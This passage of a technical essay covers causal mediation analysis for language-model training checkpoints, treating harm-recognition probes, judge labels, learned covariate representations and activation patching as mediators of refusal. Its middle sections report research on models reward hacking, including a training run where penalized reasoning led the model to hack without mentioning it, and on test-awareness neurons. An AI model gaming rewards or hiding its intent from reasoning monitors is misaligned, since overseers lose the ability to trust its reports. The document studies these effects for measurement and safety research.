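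One response is to treat the true mediator as hidden. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) does this for cases such as an antidepressant that changes the brain, where researchers have only recordings of brain activity. Jiang, Liu and colleagues train a neural network to compress the recordings into a few hidden variables, and use these to predict the outcome. They still assume sequential ignorability for the hidden mediator. Under further conditions, they prove that the data determine the hidden variables up to a linear transformation. The method could therefore estimate the effect that runs through all the variables together, but it would not show which of them, if any, is "recognition".

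Two of the conditions are hard to meet when comparing checkpoints. First, there must be more distinct combinations of treatment and covariates than parameters describing the hidden variables' distribution. Two checkpoints without covariates give two combinations, which is enough for one parameter. Second, the proof requires different hidden states to give different predicted outcomes, but a language model can probably reach the same refusal rate from many internal states.

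### Random misreading

Even a probe for the right concept makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues' probe for QwQ-32B had an AUROC of 0.814. If its scores for "testing" and "deployment" texts are normally distributed with equal variance, and both kinds of text are equally common, the best cut-off still misclassifies about 26% of texts.

Suppose the probe in the refusal example misreads 20% of prompts at random, at both checkpoints. The old model recognises harm in 30% of prompts. The probe detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, so it gives a positive reading on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of prompts. After training, the model recognises harm in 80% of prompts, and the probe gives a positive reading on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The probe therefore shows a 30-point rise when recognition actually rose by 50 points.

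The errors also blur the trained model's refusal rates:

- Positive readings consist of 64% of prompts that the model recognised and 4% that it did not. The refusal rate among them is (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.3) / 0.68 = 86.5%, instead of 90%.
- Negative readings consist of 16% of prompts that the model recognised but the probe missed, and 16% that the model did not recognise. The refusal rate among them is (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3) / 0.32 = 60%, instead of 30%.

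The estimated cross-world mean is 0.38 × 0.865 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 70.1%, while the true value is 48%. This lowers the estimated NIE from 30 points to 78 − 70.1 = 7.9. The total effect doesn't involve M, so it stays at 49 points, and the estimated direct effect rises by 22 points, from 19 to 41.

| Prompts misread | Estimated NIE | Estimated NDE | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 19 points | 61% |
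| 5% | 22 points | 27 points | 45% |
| 10% | 16 points | 33 points | 33% |
| 20% | 8 points | 41 points | 16% |

The loss is so large because training made unrecognised prompts rare. When the model recognises harm in 80% of prompts and the probe misses a fifth of them, half of the probe's negative group are prompts that the model did recognise. The loss is smaller with a continuous score in a linear model. If the errors average zero, the estimated rise in M is still right, but the coefficient on M shrinks by a factor of V/(V + u), where V is the variance of the true M within a checkpoint and u is the variance of the error. An error variance a quarter the size of V would reduce the estimated NIE by a fifth.

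Using more prompts or a doubly robust estimator doesn't remove this bias, because both fitted models can be exactly right about the probe's readings even when those readings are wrong. If the probe reads the last token of the prompt, repeated runs don't help either, because they repeat the same error.

If the analyst knows the error rate e, and the errors are unrelated to everything else, the calculation can be reversed:

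true rate = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

The 38% becomes (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 30%, and the 68% becomes 80%. The same correction works for prompts that the trained model refused. The trained model refuses and the reading is positive on 58.8% of prompts, which becomes (0.588 − 0.2 × 0.78)/0.6 = 72%. Dividing by 80% recovers the true refusal rate of 90% among truly positive prompts.

But the correction is very sensitive to e. An analyst who checks 400 prompts by hand and finds that 20% were misread has a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. An error rate of 16% implies an NIE of 21 points, and 24% implies 49 points, which is the entire total effect. The data rule out rates above 24.6%, because they would mean that the trained model refuses a negative share of the prompts it fails to recognise.

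Checking by hand also requires a known right answer. A person can tell whether a text mentions a test, but nobody can check directly whether a model "really" recognised harm. Comparing two probes is a weak substitute. If each misclassifies 20% of prompts and their errors are independent, they agree on 68%. But both use the same activations and may make the same mistakes, which would make them agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

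### Readings that contain the outcome

Random error usually hides an indirect effect. A measure that contains information about Y can create one.

In the extreme case, the reading copies the refusal. The trained model refuses every prompt with a positive reading and none of the others. Before training, the reading was positive on 29% of prompts because the old model refused 29%. The mediation formula therefore gives a cross-world mean of 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 = 29%. The trained model refuses 78% of prompts, so the NIE is 78 − 29 = 49 points and the direct effect is zero. The share mediated is 100% regardless of what the model recognised or how training changed that recognition.

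An imperfect copy also produces a large share. The readings in this table are noisy copies of the refusals and contain no other information:

| Agreement between reading and refusal | Estimated NIE | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 0 points | 0% |
| 75% | 9 points | 19% |
| 90% | 27 points | 55% |
| 95% | 37 points | 75% |
| 100% | 49 points | 100% |

A probe that agrees with refusals 90% of the time would be a good monitor. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). To catch hacking as it happens, a probe needs to follow the behaviour closely. But if a developer used such a probe as M to explain why training changed the rate of hacking, much of the share mediated could come from how the researchers built the probe.

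A harm-recognition probe can learn to detect the outcome through its training labels. The easiest labels to obtain are the model's own refusals, but using them assumes that a model that refused must have recognised harm. A probe trained on them learns whatever predicts refusal, which includes recognition but also general caution, the topic of the prompt and the decision to refuse.

Labelling prompts by whether they are harmful avoids this problem but creates another, because the labels describe the prompts and M is supposed to describe the model. Every prompt in the refusal example is harmful, so a probe that matched its labels perfectly would give a positive reading on all of them at both checkpoints, and the estimated NIE would be zero. If the model fails to recognise a prompt as harmful, a negative probe reading counts as a mistake, even though the analysis depends on such prompts.

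If a judge model can see the final answer, the answer can influence its recognition labels. Suppose a judge labels recognition correctly, except that in half of the transcripts where recognition and refusal disagree, it changes the recognition label to match the refusal outcome. The trained model then appears to refuse 95% of prompts with a positive label and 14% of the rest. The old model's rate of positive labels barely changes, from 30% to 29.5%. The estimated cross-world mean is 38%, so the NIE is 40 points and the share mediated is 81% instead of 61%. A reader would probably think the contaminated labels were better than the correct ones, because recognition and refusal disagree less often.

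The awareness score in Anthropic's audits has this problem by definition. In other studies, the developer can cut the transcript off before the answer. A model's reasoning often ends with a statement of what it is about to do, so the cut has to come before that statement too.

### What separate training data can fix

A probe that takes thousands of activations as input but is trained on only a few hundred prompts can memorise which of those prompts ended in refusal. Its readings on those prompts then encode their outcomes, even if it has learned nothing that generalises. Training the probe on one set of prompts and applying it to another removes this form of leakage, for the same reason that cross-fitting does.

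A probe trained to predict refusals still predicts them on separate data, and the better it generalises to new prompts, the closer the share mediated comes to 100%.

A probe can also score well on new prompts because of what it learned in its own training, rather than what the model learned. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, cite earlier work in which probes trained on randomised labels often did about as well on certain tasks as probes trained on real ones. They treat this as a mediation problem, because a concept can raise a probe's accuracy either through what the language model learned or through what the probe learned from its labels.

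Jin and Rinard tested their approach on a model with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid's first and last states but not the ones in between, and the probe had to recover the missing states from the model's activations. As a control, they also trained and tested a probe on the states that would result if the commands had different meanings, which had to be at least as easy for a probe to learn as the real ones. If the probe does better with the real meanings, its ability cannot explain the difference, so the model must represent something about the real states. They found evidence that it does.

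A developer could run a similar control on a harm probe, using labels that are equally easy to learn but unrelated to harm. If the probe does better on the real labels, it is picking up something in the model, but that could still be the decision to refuse rather than recognition of harm. To separate the two, the probe's training data need examples where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, and harmless requests that it refuses because its instructions forbid the topic.

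### One probe, two checkpoints

A probe fitted to the old checkpoint detects the pattern of activations that accompanied recognition there, and training may change that pattern. Suppose recognition rises from 30% to 80% of prompts, but the probe detects only three in eight of the cases in which the trained model recognises harm. The probe is then positive on 30% of prompts at both checkpoints, so the estimated NIE is zero when the true value is 30 points.

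The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose training leaves recognition at 50% but shifts all activations slightly in the probe's direction, so the probe now also flags 30% of unrecognised prompts. If the trained model refuses 90% of the prompts it recognises and 30% of the others, the estimated NIE is 7 points, although the true value is zero because recognition did not change.

Fitting a new probe to each checkpoint keeps up with the changing pattern, but the two sets of readings then come from different probes. If recognition stays at 30% while the probe's miss rate and false alarm rate both fall from 20% to 5%, positive readings fall from 38% to 32%. The developer can test either approach on labelled examples from both checkpoints, comparing the miss rate and the false alarm rate between checkpoints. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because two checkpoints can have the same accuracy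 with different mixtures of these errors.

The meaning of written reasoning can also change during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

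The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many hacks the model openly discussed. If the signs of hacking reliably indicate how often it happened, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

Using mentions of hacking to measure the intention to hack could give even the sign of the indirect effect incorrectly. Suppose there were 100 hacks in 1,000 runs at the start and 126 at the end, that all of them were deliberate, and that the model mentioned hacking only when it hacked. Intention then rose from 10% of runs to 12.6%, which explains the whole 2.6-point increase in hacking. An analyst who relied on mentions would see them fall from 8.9% of runs to 8.0%. Using the mediation formula, the analyst would attribute a 0.8-point decrease in hacking to reduced intention and a 3.4-point increase to everything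 else.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts during training, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. These results come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

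Written reasoning may become unfaithful even if nobody trains on it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from drifting far from the outputs of its starting version, learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. Possibly the starting model rarely wrote about hacking, so the penalty discouraged open discussion of it. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses written reasoning as M should check its relationship to behaviour at each checkpoint.

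### The same articles, four annotators

A learned measure can also distort a mediation analysis when it supplies Y. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) asked whether the tone of a news article towards one group of topics affects how left- or right-wing the article appears, either directly or through its tone towards other topics. Chatterjee kept the articles and tone scores the same and changed only the source of the left, centre or right labels. The labels came from Llama-3.3-70B, from GPT-4o-mini with and without fine-tuning on expert labels, and from experts at the media-rating site AllSides.

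In this first version, a workshop paper with 1,265 articles, only the fine-tuned model's labels produced a significant direct effect. Among 335 articles on foreign affairs or climate, a more positive tone towards those topics directly moved the fine-tuned model's labels 0.105 categories to the left (one category is the step from centre to left). Another 0.003 ran through the articles' tone towards topics connected with the Trump presidency. With the experts' labels, the direct effect was 0.059 categories to the left and was not significant.

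The fine-tuned model also matched the experts' labels best, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100, against 55 for Llama and 50 for the original GPT-4o-mini. Chatterjee concluded that the model had probably learned a shortcut during fine-tuning that accuracy tests could not reveal.

That conclusion was stronger than the data supported. The 95% interval for the direct effect was −0.170 to 0.000 with the fine-tuned model's labels and −0.151 to 0.045 with the experts' labels. Negative numbers mean a move to the left. The intervals mostly overlap, so the analysis did not establish a difference between the annotators. Chatterjee acknowledged that the samples were small and that the experts' labels might contain a weaker effect.

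An enlarged version with 9,830 articles largely reverses the finding. Chatterjee now reports significant direct effects with the experts' labels too. On articles about public health, for example, a more positive tone moved them 0.081 categories to the left directly. The fine-tuned model generally comes closest to the experts, while the models without fine-tuning exaggerate. When an article's tone towards Donald Trump was one standard deviation more positive, the labels moved to the right by these amounts:

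| Annotator | Shift to the right (categories) |
|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.043 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.045 |
| Original GPT-4o-mini | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.106 |

Llama is more accurate than the original GPT-4o-mini but exaggerates this effect more. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which judge model will give the right indirect effect. It would be better to estimate the effect with human labels on a subset of transcripts and check that the judge's labels give a similar estimate.

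Llama also produced the tone scores, and Chatterjee did not check them against human readings. If Llama made related mistakes about an article's tone and its ideology, those mistakes would inflate the apparent effect of one on the other. These mistakes can't be the full explanation, because the original GPT-4o-mini also gave an inflated effect and did not score the tone.

A safety study runs the same risk if one judge model scores both M and Y. Suppose recognition rises from 30% to 80% and refusals from 29% to 78%, but recognition has no effect on refusal and the two are unrelated within each checkpoint. In a random 20% of transcripts, the judge gives both measures the same label, based on an overall rating of the transcript that is favourable half the time. It labels the other 80% correctly. The estimated total effect is 39 points and the estimated NIE is 13, so a third of the improvement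 appears to run through recognition. Using separate judges for M and Y would remove this error only if their mistakes were unrelated, which is doubtful for two models trained on similar data.

### The assumption for a learned measure

Sequential ignorability concerns M, the state of the model. The results table contains only a reading of that state, which we can call M\*. Even if M itself is unconfounded, the analysis needs conditions on how the reading relates to it:

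- The discarded activations must not matter in a way that differs between the checkpoints. Either all activation states that share a reading lead the trained model to refuse at the same rate, or both checkpoints must reach that reading through the same mix of states. Nothing that the probe discards may influence both the reading and the refusal.
- The labels must describe the concept, and the reading must contain no information about behaviour beyond what the concept itself provides. For prompts of the same kind at the same checkpoint, this means P(M\* | M, Y) = P(M\* | M).
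- The reading must mean the same thing in each arm, so P(M\* | M, A=1) = P(M\* | M, A=0). Its errors must also be rare, or the analyst must know their rates well enough to correct for them.

A developer can inspect the labels and test the probe on examples from each checkpoint, to the extent that people can label the concept. But no amount of data on readings and refusals would let them test the condition on the discarded activations. When the probe responded to both vocabulary and intent, the same table was equally compatible with NIEs of 27 and 39 points.

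## When the analysis compresses its variables with a learned representation

So far X has been a short list of hand-picked prompt features, because adjusting for the full text would put almost every prompt in its own group. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) lists other ways to compress text, such as word counts, topics or an embedding (a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from the text).

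The difficulty is choosing how far to compress the variables. Keeping more detail leaves out fewer confounders but reduces overlap, as with Fotouhi and colleagues' compression of prompts and activations. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) adds that the extra detail also makes the estimates noisier.

One common tool is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces a record of, say, 4,096 numbers to 20, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the record from those 20. Training minimises the difference between the record and its approximation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also pushes the distribution of the 20 numbers towards a standard normal distribution. Neither objective involves M or Y, so the encoder keeps whatever most helps to rebuild the record, whether or not it is a confounder.

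### A feature of 5% of prompts

Losing a rare feature can make the NIE estimate badly wrong. Suppose 5% of a developer's harmful prompts are in Welsh and the rest are in English, and the harm reading has no effect on refusal in either language, so the true NIE is zero.

| Language | Positive readings before training | Positive readings after training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh (5%) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
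| English (95%) | 31% | 99% | 90% |

The trained model refuses 86% of prompts overall. It gives a negative reading on 5.45% of prompts, and 83% of those prompts are Welsh. An analyst who ignores language therefore finds a refusal rate of 24% after negative readings and 90% after positive ones. Before training, about 70% of readings were negative, so the mediation formula gives a cross-world mean of 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 44%. The estimated NIE is 86 − 44 = 42 points, all of it spurious.

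An encoder could easily lose this feature. Developers deliberately train some multilingual embedding models to discard information about which language a sentence is in, by giving the sentence and its translation nearly the same vector.

### What a representation has to keep

Cao studies this problem for health records, where a VAE might compress thousands of diagnoses, laboratory values and survey answers. The VAE compresses only the covariates, and the analyst observes M directly. Cao estimates interventional effects because the treatment may also change a confounder, L. Without such a confounder, these effects have the same formula as the natural ones, so the argument also applies to the NIE.

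Let φ(X) be the compressed version of X. To compare two treatments, it is enough for φ to meet one of two conditions:

- It is balancing if A ⊥ X | φ(X), so that the discarded information does not help predict who gets the treatment.
- It is prognostic if E[Y | A=a, X] depends on X only through φ(X), so that the discarded information does not help predict the outcome under either treatment.

Mediation analysis requires more of the representation φ(X). Under Cao's main condition, E[Y | A, L, M, X], P(L | A, X) and P(M | A, X) must all depend on X only through φ(X). Alternatively, φ(X) can keep everything in X that helps predict A, L and M.

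When both checkpoints answer every prompt, any representation is balancing, even one that gives all prompts the same value, so compression does not bias the total effect. For the NIE, Cao's main condition is that, at each checkpoint, prompts with the same φ(X) must be equally likely to get a positive reading and, given the same reading, equally likely to be refused.

These conditions are sufficient for a correct answer but not always necessary. With this paired design and no training-induced confounder, losing a feature biases the NIE only if the feature is related to both the reading and refusal, as language is in the example.

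Compression can also change what an interventional effect measures, because φ determines which prompts count as similar when the readings are drawn. If φ leaves out the prompt's language, a Welsh prompt would usually get a reading from an English one.

### Why the covariates cannot settle it

Cao proves that no training objective based only on the covariates can certify that a representation is sufficient. The result applies to reconstruction and to contrastive objectives, which typically train a network to match different views of the same record.

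The idea of the proof is to construct different worlds with identical covariates. Let ρ be a feature that φ discards, and let a coin toss assign A:

- In the first world, M = A + noise and Y = M + noise. The lost feature has no effect, so φ is sufficient.
- In the second world, M = A + ρ + noise and Y = M + ρ + noise. The lost feature confounds M and Y.

The true indirect effect is 1 in both worlds. But in the second world, an analyst who adjusts only for φ(X) attributes part of ρ's effect to M. If ρ and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the linear bias formula gives an indirect effect of 1.5 and a direct effect of −0.5, although the true direct effect is 0.

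The records look the same in both worlds, so the encoder and its reconstruction error are also the same, and the analyst can't use that error to tell which world they are in. Only a representation that keeps all the information in X is safe in every world, and that representation doesn't compress X.

A low reconstruction error doesn't limit the bias either. In Cao's linear model, dropping a feature raises the squared reconstruction error by the feature's variance. Dropping a feature with a hundredth of ρ's variance would cause the same bias as dropping ρ if its effects on M and Y were each ten times as large.

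The encoder, or a later check on it, must therefore use information about M and Y. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) proposes embeddings that keep the parts of a text that predict treatment and outcome and discard the rest. In a checkpoint comparison, both checkpoints get the same prompts, so the prompt can't predict the treatment, and the encoder would need to predict M and Y instead. As with a probe, the developer would have to train the encoder on prompts not used for the estimate.

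### Why larger samples make the intervals worse

Cao divides the error of a cross-fitted, doubly robust estimate into three main parts:

estimate − true value = representation bias + sampling error + remainder.

The representation bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data and perfectly fitted models, because those models use φ(X) instead of X. The sampling error averages zero and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The remainder consists of products of the fitted models' errors, which double robustness and cross-fitting keep small.

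Neither technique reduces the representation bias. Training the encoder on more records can remove the part caused by imperfect training, but not the part caused by an objective that discards confounders.

As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose the representation bias is 3 points and the standard error is 2 points with 1,000 prompts, as in the refusal example. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true NIE 68% of the time. Coverage falls to 15% with 4,000 prompts and to 0.3% with 10,000.

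### Cao's simulation

Cao tested this on simulated patients. Four hidden factors generated 20 laboratory values, 30 diagnosis codes and 10 survey answers. Cao then added a rare diagnosis code, unrelated to the rest, that 10% of patients had. The code made treatment and an intermediate confounder more likely, raised M and lowered Y. A setting from 0 to 2 controlled the strength of all these effects.

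The main VAE compressed each of the three kinds of data to four numbers, after training on 20,000 separate records. With 200 simulated datasets per setting, the interventional indirect effect came out as follows:

| Strength of the rare code | Bias, 3,000 patients | Coverage, 1,000 patients | Coverage, 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 92.0% | 81.0% |
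| 1 | 0.186 | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0% | 0% |

Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value. At strength 1, Cao's parameters imply a true indirect effect of about −0.73, so the bias made the estimated effect roughly a quarter too small.

The way Cao trained the encoder made little difference. At strength 1 and 3,000 patients, training it within the cross-fitting folds gave a bias of 0.185, and replacing it with principal components, a standard linear compression, gave 0.186. Adding the rare code and two laboratory values to the VAE's output cut the bias to 0.005 and restored coverage to 96.5%. Using all 61 variables without compression also worked fairly well, with a bias of 0.008 and coverage of 92.5%, but that option isn't available for the full text of a prompt.

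In the same setting, the bias in the average treatment effect was only 0.004. Cao uses this to illustrate that mediation is more demanding, but the comparison makes the treatment effect look less prone to bias than it is. The rare code lowered Y by 1 directly, but raised it by 0.8 through M and by most of the remaining 0.2 through the intermediate confounder. Its overall effect on Y was therefore almost zero, so it barely confounded treatment and outcome. A code whose effects did not cancel would have biased the treatment effect as well.

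Better reconstruction did not mean less bias. At strength 1 and 3,000 patients, compressing each kind of data to one number gave the worst reconstruction but the smallest bias, 0.076. This was partly luck, because two errors mostly cancelled. One came from the rare code, and the other arose because one number could not capture the four hidden factors. With the rare code switched off, the second error left a bias of −0.107.

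### Checking a representation

Cao's main diagnostic tests whether the raw covariates X still improve predictions once the analyst has φ(X). For each model the estimator needs, the analyst fits one version with φ(X) alone and another with both φ(X) and X, then compares their predictions on held-out data. If the second version predicts clearly better, φ has lost information that the model could use.

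In the simulation, this test flagged the main VAE in every dataset at strength 1. At strength 0.5, it flagged the VAE in 28% of datasets with 1,000 patients and 99% of those with 3,000. At strength 0, where the VAE was sufficient, the test wrongly flagged it in 2% of the smaller datasets and none of the larger ones.

In the Welsh example, the developer would predict the reading at each checkpoint with and without the extra information, then do the same for the trained model's refusals given the reading. Including language would improve both predictions. An improvement in only one would be less worrying, because a feature that predicts refusal but not the reading does not bias the NIE.

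Passing the test doesn't prove that φ is sufficient. The test can't detect a confounder that is missing from X, and it can miss one that is present if the prediction method fails to find it. The second problem is serious for text, because no simple model can take a raw prompt as input. If the developer uses a second embedding in place of the raw prompt, and that embedding also discards the prompt's language, φ will pass the test.

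The choice of prediction method also matters. For larger sets of variables, Cao used the lasso, a regression that works best when only a few variables matter, which is a reasonable assumption for diagnosis codes. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, show that this assumption is unrealistic for features from pre-trained networks. One reason is that rotating an embedding loses no information but can spread one concept over every coordinate. They argue that neural networks are largely insensitive to this problem.

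Cao's other checks are less informative about lost confounders. One recalculates the effect with different representations and reports the range. At 3,000 patients, the average range was almost the same at strength 1 (0.112) as at strength 0 (0.110), so it did not reveal that the main VAE had become unreliable. Cao also recommends choosing the representation that best predicts treatment, M and Y, rather than the one that reconstructs best. At strength 1, this rule gave a bias of 0.163, compared with 0.127 for choosing by reconstruction. None of the candidates had kept the rare code well enough for either rule to work.

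A further check is for the opposite problem, a representation that contains too much information. If a classifier can predict from φ(X) which treatment a patient received, the treated and untreated groups no longer overlap. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes this as a particular danger for text, because a learned representation of a document can encode the treatment. A developer would create this problem by using each checkpoint's own activations as covariates, and can avoid it by using a single fixed encoder that processes only the prompt.

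Developers who test many probes as possible mediators have another reason to check the representation. Cao simulated 20 candidate mediators, only two of which carried an effect. With the rare code switched off, choosing and testing the top three on the same data produced at least one false finding in more than half of the datasets. Choosing them on one half of the data and testing them on the other, with a correction for multiple tests, produced none. But with the rare code at strength 1, splitting the data with the same correction still produced false findings in 21% of datasets with 1,000 patients and 34% with 3,000.

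### Learning the mediator as well

Compressing M can make the analysis count part of the indirect effect as direct. This happens when the compressed activations omit something that training changed and that affects refusal.

Jiang and colleagues train their encoder to reconstruct the measurements and predict the outcome, while another term ties the hidden mediator to the treatment and any covariates. This last term mattered most in their tests. On 6,000 simulated cases without covariates, the error in the indirect effect was 0.056 with the term and 2.875 without it. The method worked well here even though the hidden mediator had two dimensions, which is too many for their proof to apply when there are no covariates.

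They also used real brain recordings from 26 mice, but constructed the mediator as a linear compression of the recordings plus a shift for treatment, and the outcome as a linear function of treatment and mediator. Without covariates, their method's error in the indirect effect was 2.3, compared with 14 to 15 for three competing methods, though two of those estimated the total effect more accurately. Since their method also predicts the outcome with a linear regression, the test does not show how well it would work for an outcome like refusal, where recognition may matter much more after training than before.

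Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami (2026), in *MediEncoder*, train encoders together to compress the covariates X and the mediator M. The training objective combines the errors in reconstructing X, reconstructing M, and predicting the compressed M from the treatment and the compressed X. The compressed variables then go into the cross-fitted estimator based on the influence function. They split the data into four parts, one each for training the encoders, tuning them, fitting the prediction models and calculating the estimate, and rotate the parts through these roles.

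The third term links the two representations, but it also rewards the encoder for discarding variation in M that treatment and covariates can't predict. This may be a drawback, because an analyst needs this variation to separate M's effect from theirs. The reconstruction term for M, by contrast, rewards the encoder for keeping that variation.

Bo and colleagues prove that the estimator has valid confidence intervals in large samples if, among other things, the learned variables converge quickly enough to a reversible transformation of the true hidden factors. This assumption removes Cao's representation bias, because a reversible transformation loses no information. They give conditions under which the assumption would hold, but one of these is a stability property of the training objective that an analyst can't check from the data.

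In the simulations used to test MediEncoder, five hidden factors drove thousands of observed covariates, and another five drove the observed mediators. With 2,000 covariates, 1,000 mediators and 3,000 cases, MediEncoder's typical error in the cross-world mean was 0.290, compared with 0.343 for an ordinary VAE and 0.349 for the method of Jiang and colleagues. MediEncoder's intervals had 95.5% coverage.

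These results are encouraging, with two reservations. MediEncoder's error was already 0.288 with 1,200 cases, although in theory the standard error should fall by about 37% between 1,200 and 3,000 cases. The simulations also did not include a confounder like Cao's rare code. Each hidden factor influenced many observed variables, so an encoder had to keep the confounders to reconstruct the data well.

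Bo and colleagues applied the method to data from 649 people in an Alzheimer's study, but the result was inconclusive about mediation. They estimated how much of the effect of depressive symptoms on cognitive decline ran through DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at 3,206 sites. The estimated indirect effect was 0.35 points on a cognitive scale, out of a total effect of 3.57, but its 95% interval ran from −2.15 to 3.77. The interval for the direct effect was 0.23 to 5.92, which excludes zero, although the paper's text describes it as including zero. Bo and colleagues chose the sizes of the two representations so that principal components would explain 80% of the variance. By Cao's argument, that rule cannot show whether the covariate representation kept the confounders.

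### From health records to prompts

Cao's theorem about covariate-only objectives holds whatever the covariates are, so it applies to prompts. The division of the error also applies to prompts, as long as the developer trains the encoder on separate data and the usual conditions for the estimator hold. Therefore, neither a good reconstruction nor a larger set of prompts can justify a compressed adjustment.

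The size of the bias for real prompts is unknown, and the 0.186 does not predict it because that figure depends on how Cao set up the rare code. Text embeddings may keep most of the features that affect both harm readings and refusals, or they may regularly lose a few important ones. Cao, Jiang and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues did not test their methods on language-model prompts or activations. Cao's diagnostic is also untested on them, and its success with 61 well-defined variables is little evidence that it can find a confounder in free text.

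Related work on text mostly concerns total effects. One exception is a 2026 study by Jin and Syrgkanis. According to *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026), they treat a model's generated output as the mediator between the choice of model and a numerical outcome. They identify the effects with a small randomised experiment and an offline simulator, and use confounded observational logs only to make the estimates more precise. Because the mediator is generated text, the study does not address the compression of internal activations.

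Developers could measure the risk for their own prompts with a semi-synthetic test. They would keep the real prompts and embeddings but generate M and Y from a rule in which a feature such as language affects both and the true NIE is zero. Any estimated NIE beyond sampling error would then be bias. By repeating the test with features of different kinds and frequencies, developers could find which ones the embedding loses, but they would miss any they didn't think to try.

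## Setting the intermediate state by experiment

The statistical methods above estimate the cross-world mean from runs that never combine one checkpoint with the other's intermediate state. A developer with both checkpoints can create that combination by copying an internal state from one into the other.

### Patching one checkpoint into the other

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activations with values recorded in another run. Vig and colleagues recorded those values on a different prompt. To create the cross-world state, a developer records them in a different checkpoint:

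1. Run the untrained checkpoint on a prompt and save its activation at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Run the trained checkpoint on the same prompt as far as that layer.
3. Overwrite its activation at that position with the saved one.
4. Let the trained checkpoint's later layers finish the computation, and record whether the model refuses.

The average over many prompts is E[Y(1, M(0))]. If the activation contained only the model's recognition of harm, the refusal example would again give 48%, but the figure would now be measured. Patching in the other direction gives E[Y(0, M(1))], or 44%, so four batches of runs cover all four combinations of model and intermediate state.

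Nikhil Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They compared how a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of the things a text mentions. The fine-tuned models still used the base model's mechanism, with some extra components, and it worked better in them.

Patching removes the need to assume that M and Y have no unmeasured common cause, because the developer sets M and its usual causes no longer affect it. It also removes the need for cross-world independence, because each prompt gets its own activation from the old model. Even a confounder that training changes, such as caution, does not bias the estimate, because the saved activation reflects the old model's caution while caution still affects refusal directly at its trained level. Avin and colleagues proved that ordinary experiments on the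 variables cannot in general recover this combination of old and trained caution, but a patch produces it directly.

### What a patch assumes instead

The trained model's later layers have to use each number in the saved activation as the old model's layers did. If training swapped the roles of two neurons throughout the network and changed nothing else, the two checkpoints would behave identically, but a patch would put the wrong values in both neurons and could change the refusal rate. The estimated NIE would then be non-zero even though training had not changed the model's behaviour.

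Checkpoints that share a starting point rarely differ this much. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) patched activations between five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and also looked for the rotation that best aligned the activations of each pair. Applying that rotation changed the main result only from 1.609 to 1.615, which rules out a single rotation of the whole space as the explanation. Individual neurons could still have changed function.

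A patch can also put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the key-value cache (the stored record of earlier tokens that later tokens draw on) between base models and fine-tuned versions. Most hybrids wrote coherent text. But when fine-tuned models that translate requests into a formal structure used the base model's cache throughout, 17–41% of their outputs collapsed into repetition. If a judge counted such output as "did not refuse", the damage would look like an indirect effect. Developers should therefore report how often the patched model breaks down.

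The most serious difficulty is that a patch usually changes more than the concept of interest. The neuron experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how to measure this. On questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, suppressing 30,000 of the neurons cut refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons left them at 54.5%.

To isolate the neurons' direct effect on refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the suppression but kept the part of each layer's output that lies along the model's "refusal direction", the average difference in activations between refusing and complying. The two versions differ only in that part, so the difference in refusals measures its effect, which was about half of the total drop in refusals. Unwritten awareness explained at most 39–47% of the drop, a figure that also includes the effects of any other internal changes.

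The share of the drop we attribute to awareness depends on what we count as awareness. If awareness is a separate state that the neurons help to produce, it explains at most about half of the drop. But if the neurons' activity *is* the awareness, their direct push towards refusal is also an effect of awareness, so awareness explains more of the drop. We can use patching to measure both routes, but we can't use it to decide which of them count as awareness.

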